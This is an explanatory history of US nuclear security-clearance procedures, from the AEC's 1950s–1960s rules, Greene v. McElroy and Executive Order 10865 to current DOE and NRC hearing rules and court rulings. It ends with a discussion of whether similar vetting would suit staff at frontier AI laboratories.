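Between 1954 and 1962, people whose clearance was in doubt gained more time to answer, fuller explanations and the right to question most of their accusers. The right to question accusers mattered most, and it came from outside the AEC. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of William Greene, an engineering executive who had lost his job over a military clearance. In February 1960 President Eisenhower ordered five agencies, including the AEC, to let contractors' employees cross-examine witnesses. In 1954 Congress had also reduced the number of people who needed a full investigation, mainly to bring private companies into nuclear power.

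### A quicker clearance for industry

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* replaced the 1946 Act on 30 August 1954. Although the Oppenheimer decision had come only two months earlier, Congress kept the existing conditions for access to Restricted Data. They are in section 145 of the Act, codified at *42 USC 2165*.

The main aim of the new Act was to let more companies take part. According to Young, the old rules had hindered this because they defined Restricted Data so broadly that too many people needed a clearance, and because they required a full field investigation of each person, which was slow and costly.

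Section 145 let the AEC match the investigation to the sensitivity of the work. For the new L clearance, which covered Restricted Data classified no higher than Confidential, investigators searched the files of several government agencies but did not normally interview the applicant's neighbours or colleagues. If the search turned up derogatory information, the AEC could ask for a full field investigation. The agency's own staff and anyone who used Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data still needed a Q clearance.

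A file search finds only existing records, so an engineer who drank heavily but had never been arrested could easily pass. The AEC's earlier P approvals had the same weakness but gave no access to Restricted Data.

The Act also let the AEC or its General Manager give someone access before any investigation, if this was "clearly consistent with the national interest". Traynor (1956) recorded in *Clearance for Access to AEC Restricted Data* that the acting General Manager, R. W. Cook, used this power to approve Vice President Richard Nixon for whatever Restricted Data his official duties required.

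To spread nuclear technology, the AEC began issuing access permits to companies and individuals who might use Restricted Data in their business or profession. Each person who read the data under a permit, such as an engineer at an electricity company, still needed an L or Q clearance. Permits did not cover Top Secret data or any information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.

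The AEC now had to clear people for projects it neither owned nor paid for. The value of a person's work was much harder to judge when it was part of a private company's programme, and this difficulty soon arose with foreign scientists.

### Freeman Dyson and the access permits

In January 1956 General Dynamics asked the AEC about clearing Freeman Dyson, a British physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The company was setting up a laboratory to work mainly on reactors. It complained that university theorists had kept away from industry since the war and had taught their students that only an academic career was worthwhile. Weapons work had become fashionable again once leading theorists returned to it around 1950, and General Dynamics hoped that Dyson and others like him could make reactor work fashionable too.

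The AEC had been reluctant to clear foreigners since 1949. It could not control what they disclosed after they left the country, a hostile government might pressure them, and the FBI could not fully investigate someone who had lived mostly abroad. An applicant therefore had to have very unusual skills that no available American could match, and the job had to be essential to the AEC's programme. From January 1947 to October 1948 the agency and its contractors employed 84 foreigners, of whom 28 received a Q clearance. Nineteen of the 28 were still in the programme at the end of October 1948. Of those 19, eight had become American citizens and six had taken the first formal step towards citizenship.

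The Atomic Energy Commission's *Processing of Aliens for AEC Clearance Under the Access Permit Program* (1956) proposed a version of this policy for permit holders. The company would have to show that:

- its programme could make an important contribution to the peaceful use of atomic energy;
- the job was essential to that programme;
- the foreigner had the unique skills that the job needed;
- normal recruiting had not produced an American with reasonably comparable skills.

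The foreigner also had to undergo a full field investigation, even for an L clearance, and had to intend to become a citizen. Meeting all these conditions did not guarantee that the AEC would process the application.

AEC staff argued that a ban could delay American industry while scientists and engineers were scarce. The Defense Department was already recruiting European scientists, who could receive a Secret clearance as soon as they arrived in the United States. But the staff were unsure whether their proposal complied with a 1953 presidential directive, which allowed foreigners to receive secret information only if the United States gained a net advantage. They recommended asking the Attorney General for an opinion first.

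The proposed conditions relied too heavily on the company's own account. General Dynamics was the best judge of whether it needed Dyson, but it also had a commercial reason to say that it did. When one of the AEC's own contractors made such a claim, the AEC at least knew the project well enough to challenge it.

### The 1956 regulation and two outside reviews

In the spring of 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission approved revisions to its clearance criteria and hearing procedure. It published both that year in a single regulation covering its own staff and its contractors' employees. Someone who received a notification letter could now find the grounds for refusal and the way to contest them in the same text.

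Scientists had been pressing for reform since the Oppenheimer case, but the AEC had other reasons to revise its rules. The 1950 rules predated the L clearance and Executive Order 10450, the 1953 order on the security of the federal workforce. The timing alone does not show how much the scientists' protests contributed to the revision.

Two outside reviews recommended bigger changes across the government. In 1956 a committee of New York City's bar association proposed limiting the security programmes to sensitive positions and creating a central office to supervise them. In 1957 the Commission on Government Security proposed a Central Security Office with trained hearing examiners. It also recommended abolishing the Confidential classification and letting people question their accusers whenever this would not endanger national security.

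Independent examiners would have dealt with the main weakness of the AEC's boards, which was that the manager handling a case chose the board members. But the government did not create either central office. At the end of 1964, when Young finished his study, AEC managers were still choosing the boards, and the AEC was still granting L clearances for Confidential data. The AEC added only one of these proposals to its rules, greater access to accusers, and only after a lawsuit against the Defense Department.

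### William Greene goes to court

Greene had won his first hearing in January 1952, but the Secretary of the Navy withdrew his access in April 1953 without another hearing. His employer, the Engineering and Research Corporation, told the Navy that losing him was a serious blow and asked for a meeting. The Navy answered that further discussion would "serve no useful purpose". Greene could not find another job in aeronautical engineering and eventually worked as an architectural draftsman for about $4,400 a year, a quarter of his old salary.

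Greene finally got a second hearing in April 1954. The charges now included membership in a left-wing bookshop association in 1942, an investment of about $1,000 in a radio company with allegedly Communist stockholders, and Communist publications in the home he had shared with his former wife. The letter of charges also stated that many apparently reliable witnesses had "testified" about his sympathies. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), Chief Justice Earl Warren noted that the record didn't show any of them testifying at a hearing, and that they had apparently only talked to investigators.

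At the hearing, a board member read out statements by people Greene could not identify. One was supposedly a very close friend who thought Greene had been influenced by his wife's "wild theories". Greene could not ask this friend what he remembered or why he had ended the friendship, and the board had not met him. Such boards normally relied on an investigator's summary of what an informant had said, and they did not question the investigator either.

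The board decided against Greene and refused to give him detailed findings, citing security. In March 1956 a review board upheld the decision and gave some reasons, including doubts about his honesty as a witness, though nobody had previously accused him of being untrustworthy.

Greene asked the courts to declare the loss of his clearance unlawful. He argued that the government had taken away his job and profession without due process, the fair procedure guaranteed by the Fifth Amendment. The government replied that the harm to him was only a side effect of protecting secrets, and that informants would stop talking if it revealed their identities. A federal appeals court accepted that Greene had suffered real harm but held that courts could not settle the dispute, because only the executive branch could judge who should see its secrets.

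On 29 June 1959 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Greene. Warren wrote that when government action seriously injures someone and depends on findings of fact, "the evidence used to prove the Government's case must be disclosed to the individual". He said this was especially important for testimony, because a witness may have a faulty memory, lie or act out of malice.

The holding was narrower than this language suggests. The Court held only that neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away someone's job without letting him confront and cross-examine his accusers. The government cited two executive orders on handling secret documents and several statutes, but none mentioned such a procedure. The Court also rejected the government's argument that Congress had approved the programme by continuing to fund it. The justices did not decide whether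 the procedure would be constitutional if Congress or the President authorised it.

The US Supreme Court kept to this narrow reading in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), where it allowed a naval commander to exclude a cook, Rachel Brawner, from a gun factory. The justices described *Greene* as a case in which nobody had explicitly authorised the procedure.

A lower court had already gone further in *Parker v. Lester*, in which six merchant seamen challenged the Coast Guard's refusal to clear them for work on American ships. They had received form letters accusing them of belonging to or sympathising with an unnamed subversive organisation. A board told one of them, Parker, that it believed he was a Communist and that he would have to prove otherwise. In 1955 a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that this procedure was unconstitutional, because the men had neither proper notice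 nor a chance to question their accusers. The ruling covered only the port security programme, so the constitutional rights of people with AEC clearances remained unsettled.

*Greene* did not directly apply to the AEC. The AEC's legal position was stronger in one respect, because Congress had required it by statute to investigate people and decide on their access, while the Defense Department had based its clearance programme on its own directives. But section 145 did not authorise the AEC to use evidence from accusers the person could not question. An engineer in Greene's position could therefore have made much the same argument against the AEC.

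### The President's order of 1960

Eisenhower responded on 20 February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which the American Presidency Project reproduces. It covered access to secrets in private industry through the State Department, the Defense Department, the AEC, NASA and the Federal Aviation Agency. The order partly met the Court's objection by giving people a right to cross-examine their accusers. But it explicitly authorised exceptions, which made it harder to use *Greene* against an agency that followed the order.

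A person could cross-examine anyone who had made an adverse statement about a "controverted issue". Young explains that this meant an allegation the person had specifically denied in a written answer. The order did not extend this right equally to other disputed matters. For example, someone accused of belonging to a subversive group could question a witness about the alleged membership, but not about whether the group was subversive.

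An agency could keep an accuser away from the hearing in two situations:

- **Confidential informants.** The head of the department that supplied the statement had to certify that the person gathered intelligence for the government and that naming them would substantially harm the national interest.
- **Unavailable witnesses.** The agency first had to find that the statement appeared reliable and relevant, and that ignoring it would substantially harm national security. If the witness was dead or seriously ill, the person under review had to learn the witness's name and what they had said. The agency could also excuse a witness for any other cause it considered "good and sufficient".

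In both situations, the person had to receive a summary of the evidence that was as detailed as national security allowed. The decision-makers had to take into account that nobody had cross-examined the source. If they then wanted to refuse or revoke the clearance, the head of the agency (at the AEC, the commissioners) had to review the case personally.

The government could still use secret accusers under these conditions, but doing so was more trouble. A security officer could no longer rely on a vague promise of anonymity to a neighbour, and the five commissioners had to spend time on any case where clearance was refused on the word of an absent accuser. The weak point was the phrase "good and sufficient", which the order did not define.

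An agency head could also set aside the whole procedure if using it would harm national security. Only the agency head could do this, and the decision was final. The order did not require a hearing or a summary in such cases.

The order described a refusal as a decision about the national interest and "in no sense" a finding about loyalty. That distinction might have comforted an engineer who lost his clearance for drinking too much, but it probably did little for someone like Greene. Nearly all the charges against him were about Communism, and a future employer could guess what they meant.

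In January 1961, *Executive Order 10909* (Eisenhower, 1961) amended the earlier order, partly to provide travel expenses for witnesses. The chance to question witnesses who lived far away was more useful if the government paid for their travel.

### The AEC's rules of 1960 and 1962

The order applied only to industry, so in 1960 the AEC issued separate rules for its contractors' employees. It kept the 1956 regulation for its own staff, consultants and job applicants. In May 1962 it put both groups under one regulation again. It also issued this regulation as *Criteria and procedures for determining eligibility for access to restricted data* (1962), an annex to its staff manual.

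Before the AEC granted a right of confrontation in 1962, Eisenhower's order had granted it at five agencies at once, and the Defense Department had put it into its own regulation in July 1960. The AEC went beyond the order by extending the same procedure to its own employees.

The table compares the 1950 regulation with the President's order and the AEC's 1962 rules to show which improvements the AEC had to make and which it added on its own.

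| | AEC regulation, 1950 | President's order, 1960 | AEC regulation, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 10 days | A "reasonable opportunity" | 20 days |
| Notice of the hearing | At least 48 hours | A "reasonable time" to prepare | At least a week |
| The person's lawyer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agency's lawyer | None required; a professional could assist the board | Not covered | An AEC attorney in every hearing |
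| Questioning accusers | If officials could arrange it | A right, with exceptions | A right, with the same main exceptions |
| Compelling witnesses | The board asked the manager to arrange attendance | No new power | Subpoenas from the manager |
| Test for clearance | Access will not endanger the common defence and security | Access is clearly consistent with the national interest | Both tests |
| Final decision | General Manager | Agency head or a deputy; agency head alone if an accuser was absent | General Manager; the commissioners if an accuser was absent |

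The AEC attorney, called the Hearing Counsel, prepared the agency's case and questioned witnesses. The attorney had to bring out facts on both sides and worked under the same limits as a board's assistant in 1950. Those limits had not stopped Roger Robb from acting as a prosecutor in the Oppenheimer case. The 1962 wording was clearer about favourable evidence, but the Hearing Counsel still prepared the AEC's case and so had a reason to want to win it.

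The right to subpoena witnesses, which means legally compelling them to attend, was also more limited than it appears in the table. A person who needed help getting a witness had to ask the Hearing Counsel, who was in effect the opposing lawyer and could choose whether to pass the request to the manager.

Other changes corrected faults in the 1950 procedure. The General Manager now decided whether to suspend someone during a case, after considering how serious the information was and what harm the person could do in their job. The AEC's lawyers had to approve the notification letter. A contractor's employees could not sit on a board judging a colleague, and the manager had to include a lawyer on the board if practicable. If the result was unfavorable, the person received the board's findings on each allegation before writing an appeal. The final notice also had to include findings on each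 allegation.

To see how the new rules on evidence could affect a case, suppose that in 1963 the chemist from the earlier Oak Ridge example denies a charge that she attended Communist meetings. The AEC has statements from three people: a neighbour, an undercover informant inside the party, and a former roommate who has since died.

The neighbour must answer her questions unless the AEC finds a good reason to excuse him. When she asks how he knew where she was going on Thursday evenings, he admits that he only saw her leave the house. The Justice Department certifies that the informant's identity must stay secret, so she gets a summary of what the informant said. It mentions a meeting in March 1948, when hospital records prove she was a patient. She also learns the roommate's name and what the roommate said, so she can bring a mutual friend to explain that the two women had quarrelled.

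Under the 1950 rules, the board could have considered all three statements without giving her any of this information. Even in 1963, her success depends on details that a cautious official might leave out. If the summary said only that she had attended meetings "in the late 1940s", the hospital records would not help her.

The new rules kept the burden of proof on the applicant, so a board that was still unsure about her at the end of the hearing had to recommend refusing clearance.

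### The Defense Department and the Coast Guard

Young compared the AEC's programme with those of the Defense Department and the Coast Guard as they stood at the end of 1964. The Defense Department's programme affected more workers in industry than any other. The Coast Guard's was meant to keep Communists and saboteurs off merchant ships and out of restricted areas of ports, not to protect secrets. It had grown out of fears about Communist-led maritime unions during the Korean War.

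| | AEC | Defense Department | Coast Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision on a file | Regional manager | Military security offices, then a central board in doubtful cases | Central committee and the Commandant |
| Hearing board | AEC staff, contractors' employees or private citizens | One member from each of the three military departments | One member each from the Coast Guard, labour and management |
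| Hearing | Closed | Closed | Open or closed, as the person chose |
| Getting witnesses to attend | Subpoenas | Invitations | Invitations |
| Appeal | The record, with new evidence if the board allowed it | The record and arguments only | Almost a complete new hearing |
| Usual final decision | General Manager | Central Review Board | Commandant |

The AEC's programme had clear advantages for job seekers. It was the only programme controlling access to secrets that gave applicants a hearing. The Defense Department would not begin to clear anyone until a contractor had hired them, so an employer might avoid a candidate with a complicated past without ever submitting the case to the government. The AEC also often used informal interviews, which the Defense Department hardly ever did.

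The Defense Department let most of its contractors grant Confidential clearances themselves, using the company's employment records and a form the employee filled in. If the form showed a problem, such as a past refusal of clearance or a link to a listed organisation, the company had to send the case to the government. The process was much faster than the AEC's L clearance, which always required a government decision. But it also gave private employers a role in judging their workers' politics, and a company under pressure to fill a job had little reason to look closely.

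The right to confront witnesses was more useful at the AEC than at the Defense Department, because the AEC could compel reluctant witnesses to attend and the department could only invite them. But the AEC's General Manager could still overrule everyone who had heard the witnesses, whereas a board usually made the final decision in a Defense Department employee's case.

A docker or seaman had the most say over who judged him. He could reject the labour member and the management member once each without giving a reason, and could challenge anyone for bias. But the Commandant's final notice told him only whether he had won or lost. Losing was more serious for a seaman than for most contractors' employees, because without a clearance he could not work on most American merchant ships.

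Young's comparison is more reliable on the rules than on how well they worked. He drew mainly on regulations and published studies, left out statistics, and had officials from the three agencies review the chapters on their programmes. The AEC's reviewer was J. A. Waters, who had defended the agency's handling of false information in 1953. Young recognised that the wording of the rules could mislead, because the three programmes used different tests for clearance but, he concluded, all resolved doubts in the government's favour.

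## What is left of the AEC's procedure today?

The AEC's hearing procedure survives in the rules of two federal agencies, the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors. Someone whose clearance is in doubt still gets a notification letter, a closed hearing and an appeal, and any doubt that remains still counts against them. The biggest change is at the Energy Department, where a single Administrative Judge has replaced the three-member board and makes a decision instead of a recommendation. The department also replaced its own criteria with a national list in 2016. Since 1988 the courts have mostly declined to review clearance decisions.

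In January 1975 the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's weapons plants and clearance programme, and in 1977 it became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC took over regulating private nuclear companies, and needed clearances for its own staff and for people at those companies who handled secret information. The department's rules are now Part 710 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the NRC's are Part 10. Both commit the agencies to security "consistent with traditional American concepts of justice", and the department's rules add "and fairness".

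### An arrest at Los Alamos

Suppose police arrest a Los Alamos engineer for drink-driving. She works for the contractor that runs the laboratory and holds a Q clearance. *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out what happens next.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with the engineer | Local Director of Security | "Expedited" |
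| Decision on suspending her clearance | Manager | 2 working days after a recommendation to suspend |
| Proposal to begin administrative review | Manager | 10 days after the suspension |
| Permission to begin | Director of Departmental Personnel Security | 30 days |
| Notification letter | Manager | 30 days |
| Request for a hearing | The engineer | 20 days |
| Start of the hearing | Administrative Judge | 60 days after the hearings office gets the request |
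| Decision | Administrative Judge | 30 days after receiving the transcript |
| Request for an appeal | The engineer or the department | 30 days |
| Final decision | Appeal Panel | 45 days after receiving the record |

If everyone took the full time allowed, she would wait about six months from her suspension to the judge's decision, plus however long the transcript took. The department's deadlines are only targets, and she gains no rights if it misses them, but she loses the hearing if she misses her own 20-day deadline without a good reason. The 1950 rules had the same imbalance.

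The Department of Energy's consultation with a clearance holder is the AEC's informal interview under a new name. The department may also send the holder to a psychologist. The holder can refuse to cooperate, but the department can then withdraw the clearance without a hearing, and the only appeal is to the Director of Departmental Personnel Security.

A suspension takes effect before the clearance holder has seen the detailed allegations. The Department of Energy immediately tells her employer and any other agency where she is known to hold a clearance, and gives her the reasons only in general terms. In 1962 the AEC reserved the decision to suspend for its General Manager. Under Part 710, the manager handling the case makes that decision, as in 1950.

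The notification letter must explain what the department knows and why it raises a doubt. The engineer can ask for a hearing or let the manager decide from the file. If she asks for a hearing without answering the allegations, the department treats the request as a general denial.

A pending criminal charge makes the choice harder. If the charge against her carries a possible sentence of a year or more, she must either continue with the review or withdraw. If she continues, she must answer every question, which could damage her defence in criminal court. If she withdraws, she loses her clearance and cannot apply again until the charge is resolved.

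### One judge instead of three board members

The Administrative Judge is a department lawyer with a Q clearance, appointed by the head of the Office of Hearings and Appeals. The manager who suspended the engineer no longer chooses who hears her case. Under the AEC, managers did choose, and this was the main weakness of its boards. The judge also may not discuss the case privately with either side. That rule would have barred the Gray board from spending a week going through Oppenheimer's file with Roger Robb.

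Replacing the board with a single judge has drawbacks. An AEC board was supposed to include someone familiar with the person's field, if feasible, and a member who disagreed had to record a dissent. A single judge may know little about the person's work and has no colleague to point out a mistake. The judge also still works for the department whose secrets are being protected.

A lawyer called the DOE Counsel represents the department and, like the AEC's Hearing Counsel, must help bring out the facts on both sides. The engineer has to pay for her own lawyer. If she cannot afford one, she may let the DOE Counsel question her witnesses. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2024) added this option to the rules that July. It spares her from questioning her own supervisor, as a machinist might have had to do in 1950, but it leaves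 the department's lawyer in charge of questioning her best witnesses.

Every witness now testifies under oath, which the AEC left optional in 1950. The judge issues subpoenas directly and must grant requests for them liberally, whereas in 1962 people had to request them through the AEC's lawyer. Hearsay is still admissible.

A hearing can involve many witnesses. In the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *PSH-25-0192* (2026), a case about mental health, the woman under review testified and called her husband, four mental health professionals and three coworkers. The department called only its psychologist. Testimony from relatives and coworkers matters because the dispute is usually about how someone will behave in future, and they may have seen more of the person's past behaviour than any investigator.

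The exceptions that allow accusers to remain secret come almost unchanged from Eisenhower's 1960 order, and the Secretary of Energy must personally review any refusal of clearance that relies on one of these exceptions.

In 1950, AEC managers had to weigh a person's value to the programme, using information that the person could not see. Today, the judge at a hearing is not allowed to consider that value. An irreplaceable engineer therefore gets no advantage over a filing clerk with the same drinking problem. This is fairer to the clerk, but the judge must also ignore any harm that refusing the engineer would do to the weapons programme.

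Either the engineer or the department can appeal an unfavorable decision. Three headquarters employees, only one of them from the security field, decide the appeal from the existing record. If they refuse her a clearance, she can ask for reconsideration after a year, but she needs a job offer that requires one and either new evidence or convincing proof that she has reformed.

### The national guidelines

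Until 2016 the Department of Energy judged people by its own criteria, as the AEC had done. In October 2016 it removed those criteria from Part 710 and adopted the national adjudicative guidelines, which apply across the federal government. In December 2017 it updated its text of the guidelines to match a version from the Director of National Intelligence.

The thirteen guidelines are lettered A to M. Alcohol is Guideline G, for example, and money problems are Guideline F. A common standard makes two agencies less likely to judge the same drinking habit differently, as could happen in the 1950s when someone moved between the AEC and the Defense Department.

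Part 710 also tells officials how to weigh old conduct, whereas the AEC's 1950 criteria did so only for particular items. Officials must consider how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age and motives, whether the person has changed, and how likely the conduct is to happen again. A student's single arrest ten years ago should count for much less than a senior manager's arrest last month.

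The department at first printed the full guidelines in an appendix to Part 710, so that people could read the rules and the grounds for refusal together. It removed them in 2024 because the appendix could fall out of date while the department was amending its regulation. Managers must now enclose a copy with the notification letter, so it is clear which version applies. But someone reading the regulation before applying for a job has to find the guidelines elsewhere.

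The rule on doubt works much as it did in 1950, but its wording is blunter. Part 710 requires any doubt about a person's eligibility to be "resolved in favor of the national security". It also keeps both tests from the AEC's 1962 rules.

### Continuous vetting and retaliation

The federal government has been replacing periodic reinvestigations, which the AEC also used, with continuous vetting, in which officials can review someone's background at any time. The department added the term to Part 710 in 2024. An arrest that might once have stayed unknown until the next reinvestigation can now lead to a consultation much sooner. This helps catch real problems early, but it also keeps cleared employees under some degree of investigation all the time.

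The 2024 amendments also extended Part 710 to people in sensitive positions who do not need access to secrets. A position is sensitive if someone in it could seriously harm national security. The AEC's hearings for contractor employees had concerned only access to Restricted Data.

Part 710 also has a new protection against retaliation, which prohibits officials from using a clearance case to punish someone for exercising their legal rights. If the Los Alamos engineer had reported a safety hazard before her suspension, she could ask the department's Inspector General to investigate whether her report led to the suspension. Federal employees already had this option under Part 710, and in 2024 the department extended it to contractors' employees, who make up most of the workforce at its laboratories.

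The protection is limited, because a complaint does not pause the clearance case and the disclosure has to concern something like a broken law, gross waste, abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public. It probably would not have helped Oppenheimer, whose offence, to Strauss, was giving unwelcome advice about the hydrogen bomb.

When the department proposed the 2024 changes, it allowed 30 days for public comments and received none. The changes mostly brought the department into line with national policy, which may be why no one commented.

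In August 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still carried the July 2024 wording of Part 710's promise against retaliation.

### The older version at the NRC

Part 10 keeps more of the Atomic Energy Commission's procedure. The NRC hearing examiner and the three-member panel that hears appeals only make recommendations. A senior official, the Deputy Executive Director, normally decides.

| | AEC, 1962 | Energy Department today | NRC today |
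|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears the case | Three-member board | One Administrative Judge | One hearing examiner |
| Result of the hearing | Recommendation | Decision, unless someone appeals | Recommendation |
| Grounds for refusal | AEC criteria | National guidelines | NRC criteria |
| How the person gets a subpoena | Through the Hearing Counsel | From the judge | Through the Hearing Counsel |
| Role of the appeal body | Recommends | Decides | Recommends |
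| Usual final decision | General Manager | Judge or Appeal Panel | Deputy Executive Director |
| Refusal based on an absent accuser | The commissioners | Secretary of Energy | The commissioners |

The NRC still has its own list of 13 items of derogatory information. Like the AEC's, it includes spying, falsified questionnaires, drinking and drug use. Homosexuality and conscientious objection are no longer on it, and a spouse's memberships no longer count automatically against an employee. Association with a spy or revolutionary counts only if it was knowing and sympathetic. However, the final item covers any conduct that suggests someone is unreliable or open to pressure, so the list is as open-ended as the AEC's.

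The NRC's rules are stricter about the written answer. A person who wants a hearing must respond under oath to every allegation, and the NRC treats any unanswered allegation as admitted. As in 1950, the person has only 72 hours to object to whoever will hear the case.

In exchange, they can see much more of the evidence than the AEC allowed. They can ask for the documents behind the allegations and the whole investigative file, and the NRC must supply what it can without revealing classified information or a confidential source. The NRC also tells its Hearing Counsel to "avoid the attitude of a prosecutor", an instruction the AEC gave to board members but not to Robb.

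At the NRC, the examiner and the appeal panel may not consider a person's value to the programme, but the Deputy Executive Director must. A reactor specialist could therefore lose at the hearing and on appeal, and still be cleared because the NRC needs her.

On 30 March 2026 the NRC amended the purpose and scope sections of Part 10. They now cover companies that hold or apply for a standard design approval under Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, as well as under the older Part 52. A standard design approval covers a reactor design, separately from a licence to build it. The amendment did not change the criteria or the hearing procedure, and the NRC had made no further changes to Part 10 by 9 July 2026.

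### Cases, time and outcomes

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2024) received 144 clearance cases and decided 141. Alcohol was the most common concern for the fifth year in a row, and most cases came from the national laboratories in New Mexico, California and Tennessee. ClearanceJobs (2018), a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reported 96 cases for fiscal 2017.

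The caseload has probably grown further. The office appears to number its cases in order within each fiscal year. If so, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *PSH-24-0187* (2025) implies at least 187 cases in fiscal 2024, and its *PSH-25-0206* (2025) implies at least 206 the next year. The Department of Energy's *Other Defense Activities*, a budget request for fiscal 2027, also describes a continued increase. The office had money for 15 staff in 2026 and asked for 18. It holds almost all its hearings by video.

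In fiscal 2023, judges took an average of 10 days to issue a decision after receiving the transcript. In fiscal 2020, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2021) averaged fewer than five. Both averages are well within the 30-day target, but they exclude the time before the transcript arrives, which is most of the wait. If case numbers follow the fiscal year, case 187 of 2024 reached the office by the end of September 2024 and took at least 102 days to decide, while the first case of fiscal 2026, decided on 11 December 2025, took at most 71 days. Neither period includes the months before the request for a hearing.

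The 2023 report does not divide the decisions into wins and losses, which makes it less useful in this respect than the 1953 figures from the AEC's weapons offices. However, the department publishes individual decisions without names, which the AEC did not normally do, so people can see how judges reason in cases like their own.

The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Summary of Decisions* (2025) describes a case that closely resembles the engineer's. In November 2023, police arrested a person for driving while intoxicated. A psychologist working for the department concluded that this person habitually drank, or binged, to the point of impaired judgment. The judge restored the clearance on 6 January 2025, about 14 months after the arrest. Nobody can rule out a relapse after a diagnosis like that, so judges evidently do not take "any doubt" to include every conceivable doubt.

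Four days later, in case 187, another judge refused to restore a federal employee's clearance. A department report had found that he sexually harassed contract employees and abused his authority over them. As his employer, the department could have treated this purely as a disciplinary matter. But the conduct has some bearing on security, because someone who abuses authority over colleagues may also ignore other rules.

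### Can a court overrule a refusal?

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a civilian employee a clearance because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the refusal. It reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and that this judgment belongs to the executive branch.

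The best argument for *Egan* is that a judge has no special skill in predicting who will leak, and cannot undo the damage if the guess is wrong. But the rule also protects an official's spiteful refusal if a court could expose the spite only by examining the security judgment. *Greene* addressed a different question, whether anyone had authorised the government's procedure.

Lower courts have extended *Egan* to ordinary lawsuits and to related security decisions. In *Foote v. Moniz* (2014), a federal appeals court applied it to the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, which provides extra screening for people who work with nuclear weapons and certain materials. These people must hold a Q clearance, and officials must make similar predictions about their reliability.

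The Ninth Circuit's *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC* (2026) set a limit. Roman Gonzales guarded nuclear storage sites at Idaho National Laboratory for Battelle, the contractor that runs it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he took prescribed opiates for chronic back pain, and Battelle knew this. In 2017 a new company doctor questioned the medication, and a social worker judged Gonzales unreliable. Battelle suspended his reliability authorisation and moved him to a lower-paid job, but never referred the matter to the Department of Energy for a final decision. Instead, it revoked his medical fitness certificate, and he lost his job in January 2019.

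A jury found that Battelle had discriminated against Gonzales by regarding him as disabled, and had retaliated against him. Battelle argued that *Egan* barred the claims. The appeals court rejected this argument in April 2026 because Gonzales had lost his job over physical fitness. Only the department can revoke a reliability certification, but a contractor can revoke a fitness certificate, and the fitness rules expressly require compliance with disability law.

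The ruling protects guards from employers who call every decision a security decision. But if Battelle had sent the reliability question to the department and the department had refused to certify him, under *Foote* he probably could not have challenged the refusal in court. Whether he could get a jury trial over the same concern about the same medication may therefore depend on which certificate he lost.

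A week later, a different appeals court applied *Egan* to a delay. According to HCAMag's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance*, an immigration agency withdrew a job offer after the applicant waited a year for a clearance. He claimed that officials had stalled to punish him for earlier discrimination complaints. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the court called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", which means that courts can hear such cases and the government would normally have to raise *Egan* as a defence. The applicant still lost, because the court could not judge the delay without examining how officials handled his clearance.

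Applicants at the Energy Department can also lose the chance of a clearance because of delay. If an employer withdraws its job offer while a case is pending, the case normally ends under Part 710 without a final decision. The AEC's applicants faced the same problem when contractors withdrew their clearance requests. *Egan* may also prevent today's applicants from suing over the delay.

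## Would such a system suit frontier AI laboratories?

An AEC-style system would suit a small part of a frontier AI laboratory, a company that develops the most capable AI models. A few people there can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or secretly change how the model behaves. There is a good case for vetting them closely and giving them a hearing before permanently revoking their access. Clearing everyone would be much harder because the companies own what they invent and many of their best researchers come from abroad. By early December 2026, the US government had not publicly required clearances for AI laboratory staff in general, but the National Security Agency (NSA), its code-breaking agency, was considering them for work on cryptography.

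### The NSA's proposal

Two people familiar with the plan told Reuters that the NSA might require clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. The story, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also describes proposals to give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results and to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

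The plan resembles the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information secret based on its subject, regardless of who discovered it. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because the government had classified it.

Congress wrote the AEC's rule into law, but Reuters could not find out whether the NSA's rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. A researcher who lost a job under an informal arrangement might use the argument that won William Greene's case in 1959: that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the procedure. This is an inference from *Greene*, and a court might treat a voluntary agreement between the NSA and a company differently.

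### Who has called for vetting?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the broadest proposal in his 2024 essays, Situational Awareness. He feared that China would steal the weights of a very advanced model or the methods for building one. He wanted researchers to work in secure rooms, with clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". But he thought that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed to know the key details of any one breakthrough, which suggests that the most intrusive checks could be limited to a much smaller group.

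The research organisation RAND focused on model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* because a thief who had them could use the model almost without restraint. According to RAND's newsletter, the report advised companies to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up programmes against insider threats. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to research methods. It describes five levels of protection and lists security clearances for staff, or an equivalent check, only at the highest, which is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It does not recommend that any particular company adopt that level.

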